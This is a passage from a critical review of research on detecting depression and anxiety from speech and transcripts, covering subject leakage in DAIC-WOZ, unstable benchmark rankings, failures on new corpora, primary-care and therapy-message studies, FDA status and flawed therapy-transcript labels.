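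Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much subject leakage can add to test performance. They used only the sound of the DAIC-WOZ participants' voices, cut into 6,545 segments, and reserved 38 speakers for testing. The test set was half of the segments from these speakers, 714 in number. They trained each network twice, each time on 5,117 segments. In one version, all the training segments came from the other 151 speakers, while in the other, 714 came from the unused half of the test speakers' segments.

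That single change raised one network's accuracy from 58.74% to 97.65%. The lower figure is only about four points above the 54.76% that another network in the paper scored, apparently by labelling every segment depressed. With overlapping speakers, the first network's internal representation could also be used to identify which of the 38 people was talking 91% of the time, compared with under 3% by guessing. Yeh and colleagues tried to train the network not to encode speaker identity. Speaker identification fell to 67%, but accuracy with overlapping speakers was still 94.78%, and accuracy on new speakers rose only to 62.36%.

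DAIC-WOZ has one interview and one label per person, so testing on speakers who also appear in the training data cannot show whether a model would detect that a patient has improved. A model that recognises the speaker can repeat the old label. This limitation remains even though such overlap is arguably realistic for some clinics, which will have earlier recordings of the patients they assess.

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, assessed 66 papers that estimate PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ. At least 6 had subject leakage, and another 16 described their data preparation too vaguely to check, so the true share is between 9% and 33%. Other weaknesses were more common. Only 20 papers report results on a held-out test set, and 54 rely on a single training run, although the outcome of training depends partly on chance.

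Danylenko and Unold also trained their own models with and without leakage. For audio, leakage cut the average error on the validation set from 4.98 to 3.60 points on the PHQ-8's 24-point scale, but raised it from 5.00 to 5.37 on people who were not in the training data. For text, the validation error fell only from 4.76 to 4.51, a difference small enough to be chance. People are probably easier to recognise from a short clip by their voice than by their wording. The experiment used utterances of 10 to 30 seconds, though, and longer stretches of transcript would give a text model more to recognise someone by, such as mentions of a job or a divorce.

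The highest estimate of the prevalence of leakage comes from research on audio. Sha, Qualter and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Detection* (2026), re-examined 25 studies from an earlier systematic review, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ. They judged that 12 had leakage or a high risk of it, and found only one that had repeated its training with different random seeds. The evidence for about four of the 12 is indirect. In two cases, for instance, it is that the training and validation curves look suspiciously alike.

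Leakage does not account for every good result in that group. Sha and colleagues list each study's Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. The average is 0.57 for the 12 suspect studies and 0.56 for the other 13, although the suspect studies have four of the five highest values. A near-perfect score is therefore a reason to check first how the researchers divided the speakers, but a clean division doesn't guarantee that a moderate score will hold up elsewhere.

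### Ranking 96 models on 56 people

Papers on E-DAIC usually claim progress by beating earlier scores on the official test set of 56 people. To find out whether such a small set can show which models are better, Ishikawa and Duke built 96 simple models, one for each combination of eight inputs (audio, video, text and mixtures of these), two ways of condensing an interview into one set of numbers, and six standard learning methods. They ranked the models by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set, then by their scores on the test set.

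The model that ranked first in cross-validation came twentieth on the official test. The official winner had ranked forty-first in cross-validation, and no model was in the top three of both rankings. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.70, but they put about a quarter of model pairs in opposite order. The official test is useful for separating good models from bad ones but much worse for ordering the good ones.

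Ishikawa and Duke then tested how much the winner's rank depended on which 56 people were in the test set. They drew 56 people from the set at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the 96 models again, repeating this 4,000 times. The official winner came first in 32.3% of the draws, compared with about 1% expected by chance, and its rank mostly fell between 1 and 19. In about two-thirds of the draws, a different model would have been called the "state of the art".

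Chance is only part of the explanation, because the test set also differs from the training data. Ringeval, Schuller and colleagues (2019) divided the corpus for *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* into three sets balanced for age, gender and PHQ-8 score, but not for whether a person or software controlled Ellie. A model may therefore rank differently on the two lists because it performs better or worse on the test set's automated interviews, and neither list is the true order.

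Researchers have continued to compete for the best score regardless. In *SIGMA*, published in November 2026, Tang, Wang and colleagues compared their system with 20 earlier ones on the same 56 people and reported the best result so far. Its concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predicted and actual PHQ-8 scores agree perfectly, was 0.762. The best earlier system reached 0.68, so the lead is bigger than most. But when they used the system to screen for scores of 10 or more, its AUROC was 0.89 on the test set and 0.76, a much weaker result, on the development set, which also has 56 people. They averaged five training runs, which is good practice, and found that the results varied little, but they tested all five on the same people.

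Even a reliable ranking would not show which people a model flags. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* compares 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule on DAIC-WOZ. Typical versions of two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80, so they would rank close together. Among 100 people like those in the corpus, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 who screen positive, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

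### From one corpus to another

In the third test, an external validation, Ishikawa and Duke ran two finished systems, unchanged, on other datasets. They chose systems with public code and scores that make the problem look solved. The first uses Chinese transcripts from CMDC, a set of 78 screening interviews. It turns each question and answer into a vector, estimates a probability of depression from each, and averages the probabilities. The second was built on the Italian ANDROIDS corpus and combines a text model with an audio model. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced scores of about 0.95 for both systems on their original datasets (F1 for the Chinese system, macro-F1 for the Italian one). Nobody was in both the training and test sets, so subject leakage does not explain the high scores.

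Ishikawa and Duke tested the systems on each other's corpora, on E-DAIC, and on two more Chinese collections, MODMA from Lanzhou University and PDCH. PDCH contains consultations with patients rated on the Hamilton scale, and the researchers tried three cutoffs for calling a patient depressed.

| System | Tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
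| Chinese text | PDCH (Chinese), Hamilton score 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| Chinese text | PDCH, 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| Chinese text | PDCH, 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| Chinese text | E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| Chinese text | ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |
| Italian text and audio | CMDC (Chinese) | 78 | 0.400 | 0.630 |
| Italian text and audio | E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.524 |
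| Italian text and audio | MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.425 |
| Italian text and audio | PDCH (Chinese) | 62 | 0.503 | 0.520 |
| Italian audio only | CMDC (Chinese) | 78 | 0.647 | 0.768 |

Several of these macro-F1 scores are exactly what a program would get by giving everyone the same answer. Both systems scored 0.238 on E-DAIC, which is what calling all 275 people depressed would yield. On PDCH, the Chinese system seems to have done the opposite and flagged no one. Its three scores there fit that pattern if 9, 35 and 50 of the 62 patients fall below the three cutoffs.

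A new cutoff could repair part of this failure. Ishikawa and Duke kept each system's original cutoff, and a cutoff that suits one corpus can fail in another. On MODMA, the Chinese system's AUROC of 0.672 suggests that it still ranked people somewhat better than chance. A clinic could choose a new cutoff using questionnaires from a few dozen of its own patients. A new cutoff would not help on PDCH under the two stricter definitions of depression, because the ranking there was no better than chance.

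Corrections based on one dataset can also fail on another, even when the two are similar. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* describes applying corrections from DAIC-WOZ to the 86 later E-DAIC interviews, which came from the same laboratory and used the same questionnaire. Of the new participants, 34% scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, but the typical model flagged 51% before correction. Subtracting the amount by which each model had overrated people in DAIC-WOZ lowered this to 23%. Using cutoffs that flagged the right share of people in DAIC-WOZ came closer, at 37%.

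The language of the interviews limits what the third test can prove. The Italian system's text model is built on software for judging the sentiment of Italian sentences, and Ishikawa and Duke warn against treating its failure on Chinese or English as a failure of text models in general. Its AUROC on CMDC from text alone was 0.288, well below chance, but this is hard to interpret because the model was not built for Chinese. For the same reason, they treat the Chinese system's results on English and Italian as supplementary. The meaningful evidence comes from testing the Chinese system on 98 people in two other Chinese corpora, whose interviews and definitions of depression differ from those of CMDC.

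This is enough to show that a system can score 0.95 on its own dataset and still fail on another, but not what the systems had learned instead of general signs of depression. For ANDROIDS, one possible explanation is the way the interviews were conducted, since Watawana and colleagues could separate its patients from its controls almost perfectly using only the interviewers' words. A system that relied on those cues would not have them in interviews from a Chinese hospital.

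### Is it a fault to rely on talk of symptoms?

For the last test, Ishikawa and Duke used a smaller language model, gpt-oss-20b, to rate short stretches of each E-DAIC interview from 0 (no hint of depression) to 3 (strong, direct talk of the speaker's own symptoms). They then ran text and audio models on the stretches dense with symptoms and on those with few, and compared each person's two results.

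The text model's probability of depression was on average 0.42 higher on the symptom-heavy passages, while the audio model's barely changed (−0.004). Among the 132 people with usable passages for both models, the text model's increase exceeded the audio model's change by 0.41, and this difference appeared in all five training runs.

This is partly appropriate, since a psychiatrist also learns more from a patient's account of sleepless nights than from a story about a holiday, and the diagnostic criteria are a list of symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke say the signal is not necessarily invalid, but they dispute the interpretation that text models have discovered subtle signs of depression in how people talk, whatever the topic.

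A model that has learned nothing would also be steady, so the audio model's steadiness is not a point in its favour either. Tang and colleagues found that their system's agreement with E-DAIC's questionnaire scores was 0.746 from text alone and 0.002 from audio alone. They also found that padding can make audio models seem better than they are. Software often adds zeros to short recordings so that all recordings are the same length. A network that processes these zeros can work out how long the interview was, and length alone slightly predicts PHQ-8 scores in this corpus.

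The text result shows that the model also raised its estimates for people who were not depressed. Symptom talk raised the estimated probability of depression by an average of 0.42 across 275 participants. A probability can rise by at most 1, so the 86 depressed participants could account for no more than 86/275, or 0.31, of that average. The estimates for the other participants must therefore have risen by at least 0.16 on average. Some of them presumably had mild symptoms or described a bad period years ago. A clinician would ask how long it lasted and whether it was over. A model that responds mostly to the topic will flag people who have recovered and are willing to talk about it.

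Talk about symptoms makes the evaluation itself flawed when the depression label comes from the same conversation the model reads. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each of them twice in one sitting. The first interview covered their life history. The second went through the symptoms of depression one by one, and interviewers counted the symptoms. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated with that count at 0.90 when it read the transcript of the symptom interview and at 0.57 when it read the life history.

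The symptom interview's advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues compared the estimates with a PHQ-9 that participants had filled in separately. The correlations were 0.53 for estimates from the symptom interview and 0.55 for those from the life history. In the symptom interview, the model had mostly recorded the same answers as the interviewer, so the earlier comparison mainly measured agreement between two raters.

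E-DAIC does not have this defect, because participants completed the PHQ-8 before they met the interviewer. Symptom talk therefore improves a text model's score only insofar as it matches what participants had already reported on the questionnaire. The life-history result is also mildly encouraging for software meant to work on ordinary conversation, although that interview also included questions about sleep, eating and mental health. When Li and colleagues removed the sleep item from the scoring, the correlation dropped by only about 0.04.

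## Depression in doctor's visits and text-based therapy

Depression is harder to detect in a visit to a family doctor than in a life-history interview, because the patient may have come about a sore knee and the doctor may never ask about mood. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, tested four depression detectors on 1,108 such visits. The recordings come from a 2002–2006 trial of communication training for doctors at 12 community clinics in the Puget Sound region of Washington State. The patients filled in the PHQ-9, and 253 scored at or above the usual cutoff of 10 for depression, while 855 scored below it.

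### Recorded primary care visits

Speech recognition software transcribed the visits, and a second program identified who was speaking. The average transcript has 2,374 tokens, 1,034 of them from the patient. Chen and colleagues compared 92 of the transcripts with manual versions and found a word error rate of 45%, although they think this overstates the errors because the manual versions contain placeholders for names and notes about noises.

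Three of the four methods were trained on four-fifths of the labelled visits and tested on the rest, in rotation. One used LIWC word counts. Another cut each transcript into 128-token chunks and averaged their sentence vectors. The third fine-tuned ModernBERT, a transformer that can take in 4,096 tokens at once. The fourth method used no examples. It prompted gpt-oss-120b, the open model Ishikawa and Duke had used on E-DAIC, to act as an experienced psychiatrist and estimate the probability that the patient was at high risk of depression.

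The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises positive predictive value across all cutoffs. Random guessing would score about 0.23, the share of patients who were depressed.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted gpt-oss-120b | 0.774 | 0.510 | 0.739 | 0.398 |
| Word counts | 0.742 | 0.500 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
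| Sentence vectors | 0.740 | 0.458 | 0.727 | 0.421 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.664 | 0.394 | 0.756 | 0.348 |

These figures imply that gpt-oss-120b flagged about 470 patients, 187 of whom were depressed, and missed another 66 depressed patients. Chen and colleagues chose the model's cutoff using the same patients, so a clinic should expect slightly worse results. They suggest that ModernBERT did badly because a few remarks about mood are hard to detect in a long conversation about other things. It may also have had too few depressed patients to learn from.

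In the word-count model, words about sadness and mental health contributed most to a prediction of depression. All-or-nothing words made that prediction less likely, contrary to what Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's work on absolutist language would suggest.

### The doctor's half of the conversation

gpt-oss-120b detected depression about as well from the words of the doctor and other staff (AUROC 0.743) as from the patient's words (0.736), and did better with the whole conversation (0.774). Chen and colleagues propose that doctors unconsciously mirror depressed patients, for example by saying "I" more often, but the evidence is thin. "I" made up 5.8% of the staff's words in visits with depressed patients and 5.5% in other visits, and only eight LIWC features of the staff's speech differed at *p* < 0.05. LIWC has more than a hundred features, so about five would differ by chance.

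A simpler explanation is that doctors respond to what they hear and already know. A doctor who has seen antidepressants in the patient's record will probably ask about them, and a language model can use that question to predict depression, as Burdisso and colleagues' networks did with Ellie's follow-up questions. In that case the software would often alert doctors to something they had just brought up.

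Word counts gave an AUROC of 0.557 for patients alone, 0.534 for staff alone and 0.742 for both together. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two speakers' signals are additive, but signals this weak could not normally combine into one so strong. The published averages suggest a processing error. Words with a positive tone make up about 13% of the patients' speech but under 3% of the combined transcripts, which is impossible if patients contribute over 40% of the words and the same counting method was used.

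### How early a signal appears

Chen and colleagues also tested shortened transcripts to see whether software could alert a doctor during the visit. Using the patient's first 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.675. It scored 0.587 on the staff's first 128 tokens and 0.611 on the first 128 tokens of the whole conversation. Comparing the patient's words with the whole conversation at this length favors the patient-only text, because at the average rate it takes about 290 tokens of conversation for the patient to contribute 128.

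An AUROC of 0.675 means the model ranks a depressed patient below a non-depressed one about a third of the time. That is a poor basis for interrupting a consultation, though it might justify a reminder to hand out a questionnaire. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that doctors interrupt patients' opening statements within 11 to 23 seconds. They argue that letting patients finish would preserve the early signal, but they did not measure interruptions in their own recordings.

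### What the doctors noticed

Chen and colleagues compare the software with primary care doctors using a 2009 meta-analysis, because the study does not report which patients its own doctors recognised as depressed. In the meta-analysis, doctors recognised about half of depressed patients, and 42% of the patients they identified as depressed had depression. The software's sensitivity is higher and its positive predictive value is similar.

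Part of that advantage comes from flagging more people. The meta-analysis figures imply that doctors flag about 26% of their patients, with a specificity of 0.81. In Chen and colleagues' sample, gpt-oss-120b flagged 42%, with a specificity of 0.67. The software's combined sensitivity and specificity is still somewhat higher, but the comparison is between different patients. It also doesn't show whether the software finds the patients whom doctors miss, which matters most to a clinic. If most of the 187 patients it correctly flagged had already told their doctor about feeling low, the software would add little.

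### Therapy by text message

Earlier researchers avoided transcription errors by studying therapy in which both sides type. In *Linguistic Indicators of Severity and Progress in Online Text-based Therapy for Depression*, Howes, Purver and McCabe (2014) analysed 882 transcripts from 167 patients of a British online service for cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients normally filled in the PHQ-9 before each session, and the researchers aimed to identify sessions with a score of 10 or more.

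A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 20 topics, and another rated the sentiment of each message. A topic containing "feel", "gp" and "depression" correlated with worse symptoms (*r* = 0.22), and one containing "good", "work" and "positive" with milder ones (*r* = −0.21). A classifier using topics and sentiment had an average F1 of 0.67, weighted by class size. Adding the patient's age group and gender, the session number and the amount each side typed raised it to 0.71.

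Both scores are probably too high, because Howes and colleagues divided the data by transcript, which allows subject leakage, and the average patient had five sessions. Leakage can have a large effect. In one of their experiments, a classifier given the therapist's identity and the same background details, without any of the typed text, scored 0.74. They called this result "somewhat spurious" because few therapists have several clients of the same age group and gender, so the details could identify individual patients.

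Burkhardt, Pullmann and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing emotion feature extraction approaches for predicting depression and anxiety*, kept all of each patient's messages in either the training data or the test data. They had data on 6,551 users of Talkspace, an American service on which patients and licensed therapists exchange messages. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 every three weeks, and the researchers combined everything a patient wrote in the two weeks covered by each questionnaire into one document. They extracted LIWC counts from each document and used a transformer trained on Reddit comments to score it for emotions such as pride, grief and relief.

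The resulting classifier had an AUROC of 0.671 on 1,638 new patients. Its positive predictive value was 0.612 and its sensitivity was 0.453, so it missed more than half of the documents from periods of depression. LIWC features alone gave an AUROC of 0.640, so the transformer added little.

In a separate analysis in the same paper, statistical models that each use a single emotion explain 77% to 79% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores, but nearly all of this comes from knowing who wrote the messages. The models also include a term for each patient, which captures how depressed that person usually is. The model using sadness explains 78.2% of the variation, and the model using curiosity, which had no relation to depression, explains 77.1%.

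### A weekly voice diary

Emden, Richter and colleagues, in *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark* (2026), studied speech recorded in everyday life through a phone app. Once a week, the app asked German-speaking adults how they had felt in the past week, and they talked for one to three minutes. The benchmark has 3,151 of these recordings from 284 people, of whom 128 had current or past major depression and 156 were healthy controls. Participants also filled in the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), a questionnaire with a maximum score of 63.

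Transcripts predicted BDI scores much better than audio did. A model using sentence vectors from the language model Qwen3-8B was off by 4.65 points on average and explained 34% of the variation in scores. The best audio model was off by 5.54 points and explained 6%. Predicting the average score for everyone would give an error of 6.24 points. Combining two text models reduced the error to 4.37. Accuracy fell more when Emden and colleagues reduced the transcripts to function words such as "and" or "the" than when they scrambled the word order, so the models depended mainly on what people talked about.

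The researchers sorted the diaries into six topics. The mean BDI score was highest, at 12.9, for "Distress & care", in which people mentioned fear, poor sleep, psychiatrists, clinics and changes of medication. It was 8.0 for general summaries of the week, 7.1 for social contacts and travel, 3.5 for diaries mostly about making the recording, 2.3 for exercise or recovery from an injury, and 2.0 for work in schools.

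The pattern is plausible but partly reflects who took part. Half of the participants recorded at most two diaries, while one recorded 282. The 343 diaries about schools came from only 45 people, so a model might learn to treat talk about school as a sign of good health because a few healthy teachers recorded often. "Distress & care" also mixes symptoms with treatment, like the most informative part of Ellie's interviews.

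The models were poor at following one person over time, which is the purpose of a weekly diary. Emden and colleagues trained separate models for people with at least ten entries. These models detected a worsening of three or five BDI points at close to chance level, and a worsening of seven points only modestly better. Emden and colleagues still suggest using such software to flag deteriorations of seven to ten points.

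### Why the scores are lower than in designed interviews

None of the studies in this section report the near-perfect scores that are common for designed interviews. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues report pooled accuracy of 84% for structured interviews and 70% for conversations with therapists, though the second figure comes from two studies. The AUROCs below are easier to compare, but the models were not all distinguishing the same groups of people.

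| Conversation and model | People tested | Groups to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with Ellie (E-DAIC), gpt-oss-120b | 275 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more, and the rest | 0.825 |
| Primary care visit, gpt-oss-120b | 1,108 | PHQ-9 of 10 or more, and the rest | 0.774 |
| Voice diary, Qwen3-8B vectors | 284 | Depression now or in the past, and healthy controls | 0.77 |
| Therapy messages, emotion scores and word counts | 1,638 | Therapy patients with a PHQ-9 of 10 or more, and other therapy patients | 0.671 |

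The evidence is mixed on Fisher and colleagues' explanation that direct questions about mood produce clearer signs of depression. Doctor's visits do contain little talk about mood. Words for sadness made up 0.06% of the words in visits with depressed patients (about one per visit) and 0.02% in the others (about one in every two or three visits). But therapy messages are full of feelings and symptoms, and they gave the lowest score. Li and colleagues' experiment also counts against the explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo did about as well with life histories as with symptom interviews when scored against a separate PHQ-9.

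The mix of people probably matters more. Everyone on Talkspace had sought therapy, so the classifier had to separate people who were still depressed from people who were less so, and both groups write about being unhappy. Separating patients from healthy volunteers is much easier. In the diary study, the best single text model explained 34% of the variation in BDI scores across all participants but only 20% among those with a history of depression. Primary care adds another difficulty, since tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite can come from many physical illnesses. The method also affected the Talkspace result, because averaging emotion scores discards most of the information a current language model would use.

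Sample size explains much of the rest. The highest scores on DAIC-WOZ come from its development set of 35 people, and a high score by chance is much less likely in a sample of 1,108. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for gpt-oss-120b, which was not trained on either collection. Its AUROC is only 0.05 lower in primary care. Chance could produce that difference with samples of this size, and the two teams also used different prompts. Scores therefore seem to drop from published interview results to ordinary conversation more because the interview scores are inflated than because the conversations lack information.

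### Use in clinics

Until recently, screening of this kind would have required someone to record and transcribe each visit. Many clinics now use digital scribes, software that records the consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, so a depression detector could run on the existing transcript without taking up anyone's time. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on their own computers, which shows that a clinic can do this without sending its patients' words to an outside company.

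The main alternative to detecting depression from conversation is a questionnaire that takes a few minutes. US guidelines recommend screening all adults for depression, and Chen and colleagues note that most clinics already send patients two screening questions before a visit, followed by the full PHQ-9 if the answers suggest a problem. They argue that software could help with patients who are tired of forms or unwilling to admit to symptoms on them. Their study cannot support the claim about unwilling patients, because its labels come from the PHQ-9. A depressed patient who hid their symptoms on the form is labelled "not depressed", and a model that detected the depression would be marked wrong.

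Patients would also have to know about the analysis. Burkhardt and colleagues note that people may consider any passive monitoring invasive. They think people may accept it when trusted organisations such as healthcare providers use it to support care, but may be wary of commercial companies doing the same. Kintsugi, a Californian company that sold a detector based on the sound of the voice, advertised its software to a committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as "invisible to the patient".

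### Regulatory status

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any depression detector that uses speech or transcripts. Gupta (2025), an official responsible for neurodiagnostic devices, gives four examples of authorised mental health diagnostic products in the presentation *FDA Perspective*. Two measure attention and impulsivity in people who may have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and two help clinicians diagnose autism in children. A new kind of product may have to go through the De Novo pathway, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. The FDA authorised two AI devices this way between April and June 2026, one for neurological classification and one for assessing burns, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

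Kintsugi sought FDA authorisation through the De Novo route for software that analysed 20 seconds of speech during an online appointment and sent the clinician a signal. Its evidence included a prospective, double-blind study that compared the software with a structured diagnostic interview, a stricter reference standard than the questionnaires used to calculate the AUROCs for doctor's visits and therapy messages. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) reported that Kintsugi was shutting down after failing to secure clearance and would release its technology as open source. A summary of the article mentions delays from federal government shutdowns and a lack of funding, so the outcome is not evidence that the FDA found the software inaccurate. Authorisation would not have covered transcripts, because the software analysed how people spoke rather than what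 they said.

Companies can avoid this process by making weaker claims. The FDA notes in a background paper that most commercial mental health apps are marketed as wellness products, which it has neither reviewed nor authorised.

For products that do seek authorisation, Gupta says the evidence needed depends on the intended use. The developer of a diagnostic aid has to define how it determined who was actually ill, and to understand how clinicians would combine the output with what they already know. Chen and colleagues' recordings cannot show how doctors would do this without a record of the doctors' own judgements. For a product that tracks symptoms, Gupta suggests collecting data over time to show that it reliably detects clinically meaningful changes. Emden and colleagues' personal models would not meet this standard for changes of three or five BDI points.

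## Anxiety and depression in transcripts of therapy sessions

*LLMs Underperform on Classifying Anxiety and Depression Using Therapy Conversations* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can tell from a transcript if a psychotherapy session concerned anxiety, depression, both or neither. Every method did poorly. The team, from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, assumed that disorders would be easy to detect in therapy sessions because clients come to talk about what is wrong. They concluded that language models are probably not ready for harder material, such as everyday conversation with a chatbot, but their data support a much narrower conclusion.

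### The collection and its labels

The transcripts come from the *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts Series*, which the publisher Alexander Street sells to libraries, mainly for training therapists. The publisher advertises 4,000 transcripts of real sessions in two volumes, the second recorded in 2012 or later. The clients range in age from 11 to over 80 and about 70% are female, according to *COMPASS* (2024), a study of the relationship between therapists and clients that used part of the collection. Sun and colleagues used 3,503 sessions.

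Each session's metadata lists one or more of over 60 psychological issues. Sun and colleagues describe this entry as a clinician's record of the main presenting concern, and they use it as the label. A session can be labelled with anxiety, depression, both or neither, and a model's answer counts as correct only if it is right about both conditions.

Sun and colleagues deleted words such as "anxiety" and "depression" from the transcripts so that a model could not rely on them to predict the label. This also removed evidence that any reader would use. *Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts* summarises an earlier study by Sonnenschein and colleagues of therapy sessions with 85 diagnosed patients. Those with anxiety alone used more anxiety-related words than those with depression alone, who used more sad words. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion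 may have lowered their scores, but they did not run the models on unedited transcripts.

In the publisher's online catalogue, a session's topics are only loosely tied to the client's condition. Alexander Street's *Browse Psychotherapy Collection* lists ten sessions with a man called Client "A" between November 2012 and January 2013. Only four have "Anxiety" among their topics, although an anxiety disorder is unlikely to come and go from week to week. The topics for December 14 include hopelessness, helplessness, dejection and grief, but not depression. If the metadata match the catalogue, a program that detected depression in that session would be marked wrong.

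### Trained models

Sun and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the other 20%. The oldest method was a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. It used 30,770 features, or about eleven per training session. Most were counts of word stems, and the rest were dictionary scores for emotions and for how concrete the language was.

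They also fine-tuned three transformers. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa received the first 512 tokens of each session, and Longformer received the first 4,096. For a second version of each, they split the whole session into pieces and took a majority vote of the predictions for each piece. They also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B (2023) on up to 8,192 tokens per session, enough to cover most sessions in full.

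The table below also includes three accuracy figures from an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety and Depression Classification* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024). F1 and AUROC are averages over the two conditions, weighted by the number of sessions with each label.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.549 | 0.485 | 0.705 |
| BERT | 0.503 | 0.508 | 0.694 |
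| BERT, majority vote | 0.530 | 0.351 | 0.686 |
| RoBERTa | 0.561 | 0.517 | 0.713 |
| RoBERTa, majority vote | 0.566 | 0.542 | 0.756 |
| Longformer | 0.549 | 0.565 | 0.681 |
| Longformer, majority vote | 0.514 | 0.319 | 0.568 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | 0.483 | 0.507 |
| Prompted GPT-4o (200 sessions) | 0.345 | – | – |
| Prompted GPT-3.5 (200 sessions) | 0.355 | – | – |
| People without psychiatric training (100 sessions) | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.656 |

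These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how often "neither" is the right answer. The researchers do not report that figure, but their scores allow a rough estimate. Mistral's AUROC is no better than guessing, yet its F1 is almost the same as the SVM's. This would happen if Mistral answered "both" for nearly every session, and in that case about 9% of the sessions have both labels. The study began as a Stanford class project by Sun, Ma and Fan, *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Long Text Classification*, which gives separate SVM scores for each condition. Those scores are consistent with about 15% of sessions being labelled with depression and somewhat under 40% with anxiety.

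If these estimates are right, a program that always answered "neither" would be correct about 55% of the time, and no trained model was clearly more accurate. The models did learn something, though, since the best AUROC was 0.756.

The gap between the SVM and the best transformer is about 12 sessions out of 701. The class project concluded that neural networks outperform the SVM, while the two later papers, with the same transformer scores, concluded that they do not. The class project had scored the SVM on each condition separately, so its scores were not directly comparable. The students also had no separate test set and compared learning rates and training times on the same 701 sessions used for the reported results, which tends to inflate the transformers' scores.

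Sun and colleagues read 100 of the sessions that the neural networks misclassified. Many mixed the client's problems with everyday talk, or dealt with somebody else's illness, such as a relative's. BERT was about as accurate on a random 512-token passage (0.514) as on the opening (0.503). The evidence therefore seems to be spread thinly through a session.

### Prompted models and the repeated transcript

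The researchers asked the GPT models about 200 randomly chosen sessions, checking separately for anxiety and depression. They could not score GPT-4, which sometimes answered both yes and no and in a few cases returned the transcript itself. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each got only about 70 of the 200 sessions right.

They also gave each model the same transcript 200 times, labelled with both anxiety and depression, to test whether its answers were stable. GPT-4o answered "both" every time. GPT-3.5 was wrong every time, answering "neither" 117 times and "depression only" 83 times.

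GPT-4o's perfect run does not on its own show that it can distinguish clients with anxiety and depression from those without. A model that labelled every therapy client as having both would also have answered "both" 200 times, and would have scored badly on the random sample, as GPT-4o did. Repeatedly testing GPT-4o on a transcript labelled "neither" would have helped to rule out this explanation.

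### Clients in both training and test sets

Sun and colleagues split the data by session and do not mention keeping each client's sessions together. The publisher promotes the collection as a way to follow clients over multiple sessions, so some clients were almost certainly on both sides of the split. If the split was random, the chance that all the sessions of a client with ten fell on the same side was about one in nine.

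This is subject leakage, though it probably helped the model less here than in DAIC-WOZ, where each person has a single label. Identifying Client "A" would not reveal which of his sessions were about anxiety, but a model could learn that about 40% of them were. Some clients' labels may hardly vary, in which case identifying the client would be nearly enough to predict the label.

Any such help benefited only the trained models, because the GPT models saw no labelled sessions. The comparison is therefore biased against prompting. The trained models performed poorly even with this advantage, so that finding still holds.

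### Are language models not ready?

The newest model tested in the 2026 paper is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results don't cover any model released after that month. The paper still presents them as the limits of language models "as of 2026", even though the GPT accuracies were already in the July 2024 preprint.

The label is a bigger problem, because newer models would not fix it. Sun and colleagues asked GPT whether a symptom was present but marked its answers against the topic of the session. If a client with generalised anxiety disorder spent an hour discussing a quarrel with his girlfriend and GPT detected the anxiety, its answer counted as an error. The trained models could learn how sessions were labelled from 2,802 examples, while GPT had none.

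The three students behind the class project labelled 100 sessions themselves and got 49 right, probably fewer than if they had always answered "neither". They had no psychiatric training, so experts might do better, but their score also suggests that the label is hard for any reader to infer from the words. The 2026 paper omits this comparison, although it recommends one with practising clinicians.

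According to the paper, therapy transcripts are not necessarily easier to classify than clinical notes. Everyone in the collection is a client with something to discuss, so a model cannot rely on the contrast between patients and healthy volunteers that raises scores in other studies. Anxiety and depression are also hard to tell apart because they share symptoms and often occur together.

Rerunning the study with current models would be cheap and worthwhile, to see whether they match the metadata better, particularly if the prompt explained what the label meant. Testing them with and without the deleted words would show how much the deletion lowered performance, and splitting the sessions by client would make the comparison with trained models fair.

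A rerun could show whether a model reproduces the collection's topic labels, but not whether it can diagnose anyone. A model might score low because it detected disorders that the sessions were not about. Some newer models may also have been trained on the publisher's online catalogue, which gives a summary and topics for each session. To test diagnosis, researchers would need to examine the clients, which is impossible with anonymous transcripts, or have several clinicians rate the same sessions.

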